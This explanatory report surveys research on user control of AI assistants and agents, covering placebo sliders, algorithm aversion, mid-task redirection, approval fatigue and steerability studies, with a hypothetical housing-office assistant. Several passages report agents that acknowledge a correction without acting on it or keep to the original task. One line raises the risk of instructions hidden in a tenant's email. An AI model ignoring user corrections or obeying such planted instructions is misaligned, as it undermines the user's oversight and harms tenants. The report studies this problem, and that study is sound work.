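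*The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) describes two paired studies, one using interviews and the other online. People browsed a Twitter feed with a slider marked "Popularity". One version of the slider chose posts by popularity, and another chose them at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether it worked or not. The random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with having no slider.

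Participants explained away posts that didn't fit the setting they had chosen. When the feed disappointed them, they often blamed themselves, whether the slider worked or was random. Complaints are therefore an unreliable way to discover a broken control, because users who blame their own choice of setting have no reason to report the slider.

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tried to find out what produces the effect. In their main experiment, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a working slider, some a random one and some no slider. Others had a button that merely swapped the first two threads, or a shuffled feed with no control at all. These extra groups let the researchers test four explanations:

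| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People expect the slider to improve the feed, so they see an improvement | Those who use either slider feel more in control and more satisfied | Slightly higher for both sliders |
| Clicking and seeing something change is pleasant in itself | The swap button raises satisfaction | No practical increase |
| People value having the option | Those who ignore the slider are still more satisfied | No increase in satisfaction |
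| A shuffled feed is more varied | Shuffling raises satisfaction without any slider | No practical increase |

The effect was much smaller than in 2018. The largest difference in average satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Follow-up experiments with Twitter users, who saw their own feeds, also found little difference. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the 2018 slider may have been useful even when it was random, because the feed showed ten posts at a time and moving the slider let people see more. People in the newer study could keep scrolling instead.

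The evidence for expectations is also weaker than the table suggests. Only 32% of people with the working slider and 28% of those with the random one used theirs, and they may have differed from those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for several such differences, but they deliberately didn't measure expectations, because asking about them can change them. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2022) shows how badly such adjustments can fail. It compared estimates based on users' own choices with the results of randomised experiments, and all but one of the estimates pointed in the wrong direction.

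Separate research on choice also fits the expectations account. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) report 17 experiments with 10,825 people in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* Choosing between identical options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted. When it did, some people already believed that the options differed. A slider marked "Popularity" similarly gives people a reason to believe that its positions have different effects.

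Some designers defend placebo controls as harmless comfort, like "close door" buttons in lifts that aren't connected to anything. Hsu and colleagues consider placebo controls rarely ethical on social media, where people have different goals and many get their news. They are even harder to defend in the housing assistant, because a clerk who believes a letter has become plainer may send it to a tenant who can't follow it.

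### Feeling in control without being more satisfied

In an experiment with 248 people using a news recommender, explicit settings raised perceived control but not satisfaction, and people seldom used them. This seems to contradict the 2018 result, perhaps because "I felt in control" can mean either that a person could have changed the feed or that she did. In the follow-up experiments of Hsu and colleagues, people who had a slider but left it alone tended to feel more in control than people without one, yet they were no more satisfied. The news readers may also have felt in control because they could have changed the feed.

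Rare use would also reduce the average benefit across all users. If a setting raised satisfaction by one point among the 30% of people who used it and did nothing for the rest, average satisfaction would rise by only 0.3 points.

People may also dislike the work that control involves. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, had 20 people use four versions of TikTok. Requiring a tap to start each video raised the average perceived-agency score from 4.56 to 5.25. Pausing the feed after a fixed number of videos raised it only to 4.75, which was not a significant increase, but participants liked that version best. One participant opened the app "to let myself be carried along". Hsu (2024), in *Building better settings for online content curation*, also found that people don't want direct control over everything.

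A housing clerk finishing a letter may care more about control than someone passing the time on TikTok. But she too might prefer an assistant that needs no adjusting to one she can adjust precisely. The operator therefore has to measure her sense of control, her satisfaction and the slider's actual effect separately.

### How a slight adjustment wins people over

People often abandon an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even when it predicts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that letting people adjust the algorithm's answers a little can prevent this. Participants forecast high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could use their own judgement or a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

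In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In the second, with 816 people, the researchers varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
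| 10 percentiles | 71% |

The model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so even if someone moved every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction, the average error would fall only to 15.5. People who could adjust the model forecast more accurately than those who couldn't, but mainly because more of them used it. In a third experiment, people who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

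*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) also found that people were more likely to use a model if they could adjust its predictions. When the task was to predict bicycle rentals, 73.9% of those who could adjust the model's prediction by up to 50 bicycles chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't. Charts of how the model worked made no significant difference to that choice. The charts might have a small effect on accuracy that the study was too small to detect.

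These adjustments were real rather than placebos, and an operator with a good assistant could reasonably offer a small one to encourage reluctant staff. But the share of people who chose the model hardly depended on how much they could change it. If clerks adopt the housing assistant after it gains a formality slider, the operator learns that they like having a say, but not whether the slider can make a chatty letter formal. A slider that barely works might win over just as many clerks.

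### Comparisons and previews

Users need to see a control's effect to judge it for themselves. In *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025), ten people compared three sets of controls for feeds on the social network Bluesky, each larger than the last. Their experience depended more on whether they could check and repair the results than on how many controls they had. The sample is too small to settle the question, but the result gives designers something to investigate.

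The simplest aid shows the letter before and after a change, side by side, with the differences marked. This reveals side effects, such as a missing phone number, that a clerk could overlook when reading only the new letter. When DimSteer offered a view like this, most participants opened it.

A comparison of old and new output can mislead users too. The random slider in the 2018 study also changed the feed, so a display of old and new posts would have shown many differences. People would have needed to see each post's number of likes to tell that popularity hadn't changed. A language model's wording also varies from run to run, so the assistant can write a second draft at the old setting to show how much the text changes when the setting stays the same. If the two drafts at the old setting differ as much as the old and new drafts do, the slider may have done nothing. Showing each draft's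 word count and a formality score would make the direction of a change easier to see.

Comparing one letter with and without a setting shows little about how the setting will affect other letters. Before a clerk saves a setting, the assistant could preview it on a repair notice, an arrears letter and a letter to an elderly tenant. She might find that "formal" suits the first two but makes the third hard to follow. Reading three pairs of letters takes time, so previews make more sense for lasting changes than for a single letter. The software can make checking faster by listing any required details missing from the new versions.

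### Records, resets and notices

People also lose track of settings or misunderstand them. In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online* (Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2020), all 36 people who looked for Facebook's feed settings struggled to find at least one, and many misinterpreted what the settings did. Yet 94% changed at least one when the researchers showed them the settings. Earlier research cited in the paper found that Facebook users who had sorted their feed by date didn't know that Facebook switched it back to "Top Stories" after a while.

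A record of active settings can help users see why an assistant responded as it did. For a housing assistant, this could be a short list beside each draft, showing each setting's current value, who chose it and when it expires. Suppose a clerk has asked for two pages but keeps getting one. If the list shows "Length: one page, set by the office", she knows that the office's setting has overridden her request and can stop rewording it. The list should also include anything the assistant has inferred about her, since she can't correct a stored preference she doesn't know about.

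Undo reverses the last change, while a reset restores the office's defaults in one step. Both make it safer to experiment, and a reset also helps to find the cause of a problem. If a clerk's letters are still stiff after she resets everything, her settings weren't the cause. This test works only if the reset also opens a new conversation, without the earlier stiff drafts, and clears any note in the assistant's memory that she prefers stiff letters. A reset can't recall a letter she has already sent, so she needs to see the preview before sending.

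An update to the model can change what a saved preference does without changing its label, as happened when ChatGPT's "Extended" setting began to give less reasoning. To catch this, the operator can run saved requests with the most common preferences on the old and new models. If a setting of "formal" used to raise the formality score by 1.2 points and now raises it by 0.4, the operator should send the clerks who use it a notice with a letter from each model and a suggested new value. The operator shouldn't send notices for differences no larger than those between repeated runs of the same model, or clerks will stop reading them. If the developer has withdrawn the old model, the operator should explain in the notice that a reset can't bring it back.

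### Testing a control against an inert copy

To find out whether a control is a placebo, an operator can randomly assign people to a working or an inert version and compare the results. Clerks would realise that a slider was inert if it returned exactly the same letter, so the inert slider should have the model write the letter again with unchanged instructions. The wording will then vary, but the formality won't change systematically. Because this test deceives people, the operator should use practice letters that nobody will send, get clerks' consent to a test in which some features may not work, and explain everything afterwards.

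Suppose the operator recruits 240 clerks from several housing offices. Each clerk takes six practice letters and moves the slider two steps towards "formal", which should raise formality by two points on a seven-point scale. Readers who don't know which version produced a letter score its formality before and after. The clerks rate how much control they felt and how satisfied they are. Half of them also have a comparison view, which makes four groups of 60. The numbers here are invented:

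| Version | Measured change in formality | Perceived control (out of 7) | Satisfaction (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert slider | 0.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Working slider | 1.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Inert slider with comparison view | 0.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Working slider with comparison view | 1.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

The working slider raises formality by 1.2 points and the inert one doesn't, so the working slider is not a placebo, but it is miscalibrated because clerks asked for two points. Without the comparison view, clerks could hardly tell the two sliders apart, and rated their control at 5.1 with the working slider and 4.9 with the inert one. If the standard deviation of the ratings is 1.3 points, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of 60 is about 0.5, so this difference of 0.2 could easily be chance. An operator that had tested only the working slider might have credited the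 5.1 to the slider's effect on the letters, without learning that a slider with no effect scored almost as high.

With the comparison view, the difference in perceived control grows to 2.4 points. Clerks with the inert slider can see that it isn't working, and their satisfaction falls as well. Because the view shows clerks whether the slider works, the operator should include it when releasing the slider. The operator should also strengthen the slider so that two steps produce a change closer to two points, then check again for side effects.

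If the measured change had been zero for both sliders, the supposedly working one would also have been a placebo, however much clerks liked it. If clerks with the inert slider had still rated their control at 4.9 with the comparison view open, the view would probably have been drawing their attention to random differences in wording, and the operator would have had to redesign it.

The operator could also run the test during ordinary work, with a slider that clerks are free to ignore, but this would require far more clerks. To keep the comparison random, the operator would have to include everyone in each group, even those who never touched the slider. If only 30% used it, the average effect would be 30% of the effect among users, and detecting it would take about 1/0.3² ≈ 11 times as many clerks.

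## Redirecting an AI agent during a task

A comparison view helps a clerk who reads each letter before it goes out. She can't check every letter this way if she hands the whole job to an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools. Suppose she asks it to write to 300 tenants in arrears. For each tenant, the agent opens the record, works out the sum owed, drafts a letter, logs it and sends it. That makes 1,500 actions over several hours, and she might see a few dozen of them.

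A mistake near the start can spoil everything that follows. If an agent writing letters about account balances opens last month's figures, every letter will state the wrong sum, although each one looks fine. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. Nobody can take back a letter once the agent has sent it.

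*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines an agent's steerability as its ability to "expose and respond to human control signals" throughout a task. To expose these signals, the agent has to recognise when it is about to choose between approaches or commit to one, and show the user. A clerk, for example, may not want to approve every click but may want a say in which balances the agent uses. According to the paper, current coding agents offer weak support for steerability.

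### Editing the plan

An agent is easiest to redirect before it has done anything. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and edits files. If a request is unclear, the prototype asks a question. It then lists its intended steps in ordinary sentences, which the user can rewrite before accepting the plan. A user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official charger for a Surface laptop might replace "Amazon" with Microsoft's own shop. The housing clerk might add "for December" to "open the balances file".

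Editing an agent's plan works only if the agent then follows the edited plan. In Magentic-UI, a lead model repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs to change. A plan written as a computer program could express more, but fewer users could check it.

Mozannar and colleagues used a simulated user to measure how much human help improves an agent's accuracy. The simulated user was a second model that commented on the agent's plans and answered its questions. The test had 162 questions that can require web searches, reading files and running code. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone, 42.6% when the simulated user was a stronger model, and 51.9% when the simulated user was no stronger than the agent but had a human-written plan for each question. With the plans, the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

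Steering accounts for only part of the gain. In the best condition, the simulated user supplied the answer in 18% of tasks because the agent hadn't reached one. It also gave the answer away in about 6% of the other tasks. The experiment didn't separate the effect of comments on the plan from the effect of help given later.

Twelve people also tried the system on three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and pricing aquarium tickets. Many edited the plan to add their own preferences, and four said the system followed it faithfully, but three were disappointed when it didn't adopt their changes. Ten tried to change the plan while the system was working, with mixed success. One complained that it had "a set idea of what it wanted to do". A user can catch an ignored edit early by comparing the step they edited with the agent's first few actions.

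### Deciding which actions need approval

A plan can't cover everything, so the clerk also needs to be able to approve or reject certain actions just before the agent takes them. The agent has to stop in time, describe accurately what it is about to do, and wait. Magentic-UI always asks for approval before uploading a file and never before scrolling. A click might open a menu or pay for an order, so a separate model decides whether it needs approval. Half of the 12 participants saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, though several wanted to approve payments. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no.

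People who face many permission requests stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests. Most commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show that people approve requests without reading them.

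In an experiment, paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most manual approvals with the automated check. But these facts are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

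The automated check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, so it would not catch letters that use another month's balances when the clerk wanted December's. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people think more about direction when they review a plan. The housing office could therefore have the clerk approve the plan and the first ten letters, and use ordinary code to check the sums in the rest. If she approves letters within a second or two, or without opening them, she has stopped reading them.

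### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with an agent, they manually approve fewer of its actions and interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The paper also measured interruptions per turn, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% among experienced users.

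Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who give up early, and may attempt harder tasks. The interruption rate doesn't measure how many serious mistakes users missed.

People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements. The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Claude itself classified these reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

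In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. In the arrears job, one action in five sends a letter, which can't be unsent.

### Sending a message while the agent works

After 180 letters, the clerk learns that tenants with payment plans shouldn't get a letter, and types "Skip anyone with a payment plan." The agent has to read this before its next action, recognise it as her instruction, and work out which finished and unfinished work it affects.

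In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 165 website tasks. A message sent 60% of the way through added, corrected or withdrew a requirement. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 about 23%. The comparison runs never received the message, so they don't show how the models would have done with the full request from the start. Some of the failures may be due to the difficulty of the tasks rather than the mid-task change.

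In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from Randyland instead. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the form and recalculated before answering. An agent can acknowledge a correction without acting on it, so users should check what it does next rather than rely on a reply such as "Understood".

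A model can also receive a message while it is still reasoning. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) stopped open models partway through maths and programming problems, inserted a correction, and let them continue. For example, one problem gave a range of scores starting at 0, and the correction changed the starting score to 1. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when corrections came late. When corrections were inserted 30% of the way through, about 80% of the errors came from what the researchers call self-doubt, in which a model questions the correction and continues with the original problem.

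A short note in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user, solved this on the easier maths problems but helped less on competition maths and programming. An operator must attach the note only to messages that come from the clerk, or it would also mark instructions hidden in a tenant's email as verified.

When asked to hurry on hard tasks, some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. These experiments used single problems and no tools, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

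Even if the agent understands a message, it may read it too late. If it sends a letter every 20 seconds and reads messages only after each batch of 30, it can keep sending letters for up to ten minutes before it reads the clerk's message. The log will then list letters that went to tenants with payment plans after the clerk sent the message. To prevent this, the agent should check for messages before each letter, and the software could hold outgoing letters for an hour.

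As in any long conversation, the software may shorten the record of the task, and the agent can then lose a correction it has already followed. The clerk would see the agent skip tenants with payment plans for a while and then start writing to them again.

*CohortFlow* (2026) describes an agent that selects groups of patients and stores the task's requirements in a structured specification. A model translates each correction into additions, removals or changes, and ordinary code merges them into the specification without altering the other requirements. The system finishes each update before interpreting the next correction, so it never applies a correction to an outdated version. The housing agent could keep a similar list of requirements where the clerk can see it, and reread it before each letter.

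### Pausing and going back

Pausing gives the clerk time to investigate without more letters going out. The agent has to stop at a sensible point, because stopping after it logs a letter but before it sends it would leave a false record. It also has to check what has changed before it resumes. Magentic-UI lets users pause the agent, take over its browser and hand it back, and asks them to tell the agent about any changes. Study participants stepped in when the agent made mistakes, such as looking for hotels in a blog post instead of on a travel site.

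People often notice a mistake several steps after it happened. Four of the 12 participants wanted to change a completed step and run the task again from there. The agent needs saved copies of its files and plan from each step to do this, and a record of which earlier results each later step depended on. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) proposes letting users of coding agents replace or reject a single action, see what else this affects, and keep the work that is still valid.

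If the clerk discovers after 180 letters that the balances are wrong, the agent could return to the step where it opened the file, keep the tenants' addresses and recalculate the balances. Like undo in an ordinary interface, this can't recall letters that have already gone out, so the agent should list the tenants who received a wrong letter and draft corrections for her to approve.

### Saving a correction for next time

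The clerk will have to explain payment plans again next month unless the agent saves her correction. Magentic-UI can turn the record of a finished task, including the user's messages, into a plan that she can edit and attach to a later task. Mozannar and colleagues didn't test this with their participants, whose sessions lasted only an hour. *From Watching to Steering* proposes turning users' interventions into reusable skills, since current agents rarely learn from earlier interactions.

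As with edits used for training, the agent may save the wrong rule. If the clerk said "Skip Mr Shah" because he has a payment plan, a rule to skip him is too narrow, and it will be wrong once his plan ends. The agent should show the clerk the rule before saving it.

### Steering comes after competence

An agent's failure after a correction may come from poor steering or from an inability to do the task at all. Gao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Behavioral Steerability in Behavior Foundation Models*, distinguish the two in RoboSteer, a test of models that turn instructions into whole-body movements for humanoid robots. If a robot told to raise its right leg falls over, it has failed at the basic movement, so the fall doesn't show how well it can be steered.

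RoboSteer has three levels of steering. These are the scores of the six models that take text instructions, out of nine tested:

| Level | What the robot has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic movement | Produce a realistic movement that matches the request | 83–115 |
| 1. Conditional | Follow a complete description or example, or fill in the missing part of one | 44–68 |
| 2. Constraint | Also obey a limit, such as keeping the arms still | 13–23 |
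| 3. Compositional | Follow a sequence of instructions from text, speech, video and images | 31–42 |

The score at level $l$ is

$$BS_l = BG \times \prod_{k=1}^{l} IR_k,$$

where $BG$ is the score for the basic movement and each $IR_k$, between 0 and 1, measures how fully the robot carries out what level $k$ adds. With a basic score of 100, an $IR_1$ of 0.6 and an $IR_2$ of 0.3, a model would score 60 at level 1 and 18 at level 2. A poor basic movement lowers every later score.

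All six models scored higher at level 3 than at level 2, even though multiplying by another fraction can't raise a score. This is probably because each level has its own tasks, so the higher scores don't show that combining instructions is easier than obeying a limit. The results still show that models that move well can be hard to steer.

Keeping the arms or legs still was the hardest limit on average. The six models managed it in 0.3% to 11% of attempts, calculated by dividing the steered scores by the basic ones. Gao and colleagues suspect that training teaches these models how whole bodies move but not how to control separate parts.

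The models scored much higher on speed, at 50% to 56%, with two at exactly 50%, but these scores may be little evidence that they followed the requests. A model passes the test with any change in the requested direction, so one that ignored the request could pass about half the time if requests to speed up and slow down were equally common.

RoboSteer supplies all the instructions before the robot moves, so it doesn't test how the robot handles a change midway through a task. But an operator can still follow its order of testing competence first and steering second. The operator can give the housing agent the full request at the start of 100 practice tasks, then repeat the tasks with one requirement held back until the middle. If the agent completes 90 tasks the first way and 60 the second, it is competent at the job but hard to redirect.

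## Testing steerability with human participants

Giving an agent the whole request at the start shows whether it can do the job at all. Tests that use letters or pictures need a similar check, because a clerk who can't get the letter she wants may be asking for one the assistant can't write. Vafa and colleagues, whose formula separates the producibility gap from the steerability gap, rule this out by asking people to reproduce something the model has already made.

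### Reproducing a known output

The researchers sample an output, such as a picture, from a model and show it to a participant without the prompt that produced it. The participant gets a few attempts at prompting the same model to make something as similar as possible. Other people then rate how similar the results are to the original.

This procedure gives every participant a known goal. If $x_g$ is the goal picture and $d(x_g, x)$ is the difference that raters see between it and another picture $x$, the value of $x$ to the participant is

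$$r(x) = -d(x_g, x).$$

The goal picture has the highest possible value, 0. The model has already produced that picture, so the highest value in the producible set is also 0, and the producibility gap is zero. The whole loss is therefore the steerability gap, $d(x_g, h)$, where $h$ is the picture the participant ends up with.

We can't draw this conclusion when the goal comes from outside the model. For *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) had 1,893 people try to copy stock images with DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3 in December 2023. A poor copy could be due to either gap.

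### Ten image models

Vafa and colleagues tested ten image models, including DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. They had 277 participants try to reproduce 554 goal pictures, with five attempts at each. Separate raters imagined they had been trying to make the goal picture and had got the participant's picture instead. They were dissatisfied 60% of the time (very dissatisfied 27% of the time) and very satisfied only 10% of the time.

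Trying again helped less than one might expect. Raters judged the fifth picture closer to the goal than the first in 62% of 554 comparisons. Chance would give 50%, and luck is unlikely to explain the difference. In the other 38%, four more attempts hadn't brought the participant closer to the goal. The share that improved ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon-flash.

Raters also judged whether a participant's prompt better described the goal picture or the picture the model made from it. If a model follows prompts closely, raters should usually choose the model's picture. Yet they chose the goal picture for 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts. So participants often described the goal well enough, but the models didn't follow the description.

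Part of the gap came from the random seed rather than the wording. Participants didn't know which seed had produced the goal picture, so even the original caption would probably have given them a different picture. In a further test, letting people choose seeds made no significant difference, but some of these models have over four billion seeds to choose from.

A researcher could measure the effect of not having the seed by running the original caption with new seeds and having raters score how similar the results are to the original picture. Suppose those pictures average 8 out of 10 and participants' pictures average 5. Participants then lose 2 points because they don't have the seed and 3 because of their prompts, so better wording could recover only those 3 points.

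### Learning or luck

Participants' best pictures scored 23% higher on average than their first ones on DreamSim, the automatic measure of similarity. Some of that gain would have appeared even if participants had learned nothing, just as someone who rolls a die five times averages 3.5 on the first roll and 5.4 on the best of the five.

To estimate how much of participants' improvement required no feedback, Vafa and colleagues took 100 participants' first prompts and had GPT-4o write variations of each one. GPT-4o saw neither the goal nor any of the pictures. The researchers made a picture from each variation and compared the best one with the participant's first picture, counting the gain as zero if none was closer to the goal. With four variations, the same number as the participant's later attempts, this rewriting achieved 52% of the human improvement. With 20, it achieved 87%.

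The researchers asked GPT-4o for "more detailed" variations, and extra detail may improve prompts in general, so the 52% may not all be luck. Running the first prompt four more times unchanged would show how much of it comes from the generator's randomness alone. Participants could still see the goal picture, so the remaining 48% may come from adding things they had forgotten to mention rather than from learning how the model responds.

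Jahani and colleagues found clearer evidence that people adapt to a model. They reduced the role of luck by making ten pictures from each prompt and averaging the scores. People using DALL-E 3 copied the target images more closely than people using DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, they got only 51% of that improvement. The rest came from people writing differently for DALL-E 3, including prompts that were 24% longer on average. When run on DALL-E 2, the prompts written for DALL-E 3 did not score significantly better than the DALL-E 2 users' prompts.

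### Rewriting headlines

Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller study with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model first rewrote news headlines in a particular style and tone. The 62 participants then saw an original headline and its rewrite, and had five attempts to get the same model to turn the original into the rewrite. Their instructions couldn't include words that appeared only in the rewrite, so they couldn't just tell the model to print it.

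Raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the results. They judged the last attempt closer to the goal than the first in 47% of cases (standard error 3 percentage points), so there was no sign that trying again helped.

One participant had to turn "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night" into "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant first asked for the tone of a sceptical scientific article, and the result included both "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination". The participant then asked the model to highlight the artist's "high-pitched voice", probably to hint at the forbidden word "Sopranos", and the model wrote "High Notes of Heredity". By the fifth attempt, the headline had lost its scientific tone and was arguably further from the goal than the first.

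### Counting prompts

An earlier study, *ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2023), measured steerability by how many prompts people needed to get a good result. The researchers released an online game in which players tried to match a target picture. After each prompt, players saw the new picture and an automatic similarity score from 0 to 100. The researchers recorded 51,026 prompts for 191 targets and defined steerability as the expected number of prompts needed to score at least 81.

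Many players stopped before reaching 81, so averaging only the successful games would leave out the hardest cases. Vodrahalli and Zou divided the scores into five bands and counted how often a player's next prompt moved them from one band to another. They then simulated players who moved at those rates until they reached the top band. The simulation is a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of the next step depend only on the current position.

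The calculation is easier to follow with three bands. Suppose 60% of first prompts for a picture score in the low band and 40% in the middle. After a low score, the next prompt is equally likely to score low or middle. After a middle score, it falls to low 20% of the time, stays in the middle 40% of the time and reaches the top 40% of the time. If $L$ and $M$ are the expected numbers of further prompts from the low and middle bands, then

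$$L = 1 + 0.5L + 0.5M, \qquad M = 1 + 0.2L + 0.4M.$$

The solution is $L = 5.5$ and $M = 3.5$. Including the first prompt, a player needs an average of 1 + 0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.7 prompts.

A count of prompts is easy to turn into a clerk's working time, but it doesn't separate skill from luck, since a player whose scores rise and fall at random will eventually reach the top band. In the game, a new prompt raised the score only 48.6% of the time. The method also assumes that people who gave up would have progressed like those who continued, although they may have given up because they were stuck.

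Some of the game's targets were pictures the model had made, but 77 were photographs or other real images. For every target, the researchers adjusted the scale so that a hidden caption would score 100 with the seed that players used, which meant players could always reach the top band. For a photograph, a score of 100 means only that the player's picture is as close to the photograph as the picture made from the caption is.

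### No repetition with current models

The models in both the reproduction study and the game date from 2024 or earlier. Current language models may well do better on the main task, but no published study appears to have repeated either test with human participants and models from 2025 or 2026.

The closest recent test replaced the human participant with a model. In *The Image Reconstruction Game*, Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 compare a target with an image generator's latest picture and describe what to correct, for up to ten turns. The generator could revise its previous picture, which Vafa and colleagues' participants couldn't ask for. According to automatic judges, pictures from a Gemini 3.1 generator improved over the turns, but those from GPT-Image-1.5 didn't on average, and in about a third of cases its final picture was worse than its first.

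Repeated correction can therefore still fail with a newer generator. However, the targets were charts, diagrams and photographs from elsewhere, so these results mix the two gaps. The corrections also came from GPT-5.2, and people might give different ones.

### Objections to the reproduction test

Participants had no use of their own for the pictures they were copying. Someone with a real project might try harder, or discover halfway through that she prefers a different picture. Unlike real users, participants could also see exactly what they were aiming for. The 60% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people are disappointed in ordinary use, especially since the goals came from random captions rather than real requests. The best defence of the test is that it can still compare models or interfaces fairly, because people get the same kind of goal with each.

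In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026), 128 people chose their own goals. Some wrote prompts, while others used a system that asked them questions, such as which of several pictures best matched their vision. People who used the system rated the match between the result and their intention 19.8% higher. But only the participants could judge that match, and the questions may have changed what they wanted. Wen and colleagues report that the questions helped people discover preferences they initially couldn't put into words.

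Similarity to the goal is also only one part of an output's value. A letter could serve the tenant just as well as the goal letter even if every sentence were different. A near-perfect copy could do serious harm if it gave the wrong appeal deadline. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by asking raters how satisfied they would be, as well as how similar the pictures were.

Researchers can also replace similarity with another score, such as usefulness to the tenant, but the difference in scores then gives only a minimum for the steerability gap. If the goal letter scores 8, the best letter the model can write scores at least 8, so a clerk who gets one that scores 5 has a gap of at least 3. The gap could be larger, because the model might be able to write a letter that scores 9.

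The ban on words from the goal headline made the task artificially hard. A real editor would type "Sopranos" instead of hinting at it. But people who write real requests don't have the finished text in front of them, and without some restriction the task would test only copying. The image study had no such ban, and its participants struggled too. For letters, the operator could allow names, dates and single words but forbid copying phrases of three or more words. It could also describe the tenant's situation to the clerk without showing her the goal letter.

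### Planning a study

Suppose the operator wants to know whether adding a formality slider to the housing assistant's text box would help clerks get better letters. The test should use both assigned and personal goals. For the assigned goals, the assistant writes letters from hidden instructions, and clerks try to reproduce them with or without the slider. For the personal goals, each clerk brings a letter from her own work, much as Mallavarapu and Gu combined shared texts with one that each participant chose. If the slider helps only with the assigned letters, it may be little use in the office.

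The number of attempts affects what the study measures. In *POET* (2025), people rated each new set of pictures and could stop once they were satisfied, or after five further prompts. That resembles ordinary use, but the final ratings depend on people's patience as well as on the system. The operator could instead ask every clerk to make five attempts and mark the first letter she would have sent. The operator would then see both how good the letters become and how much work each clerk thinks they are worth.

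Raters should be other housing staff who don't know which interface or attempt produced a letter. People should do the rating even though software would be cheaper, because *CLPIPS* (2026) cites evidence that standard measures of image similarity match people's judgements only moderately well, and Hakimov and colleagues found their automatic judges more lenient than people. Several people should rate each letter, because human raters also disagree. The similarity scores from the three human raters in Hakimov and colleagues' study had an average correlation of only 0.48. For a personal goal, the clerk's own rating is essential, because only she knows what she wanted.

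The operator also needs to know how much the letters would improve by chance. It can rerun each clerk's first instruction four times, and have a model rewrite that instruction four times without seeing the drafts. If clerks are learning from the drafts, they should beat both baselines. Comparing the real slider with one that does nothing would again show whether its benefit is a placebo effect.

The study also has to be large enough to detect an improvement. If later letters really beat first ones 62% of the time, about 130 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true share is 55%, the operator would need about 780 for the same chance. Several letters from one clerk provide less information than the same number from different clerks, because she is likely to make the same mistakes in all of them.

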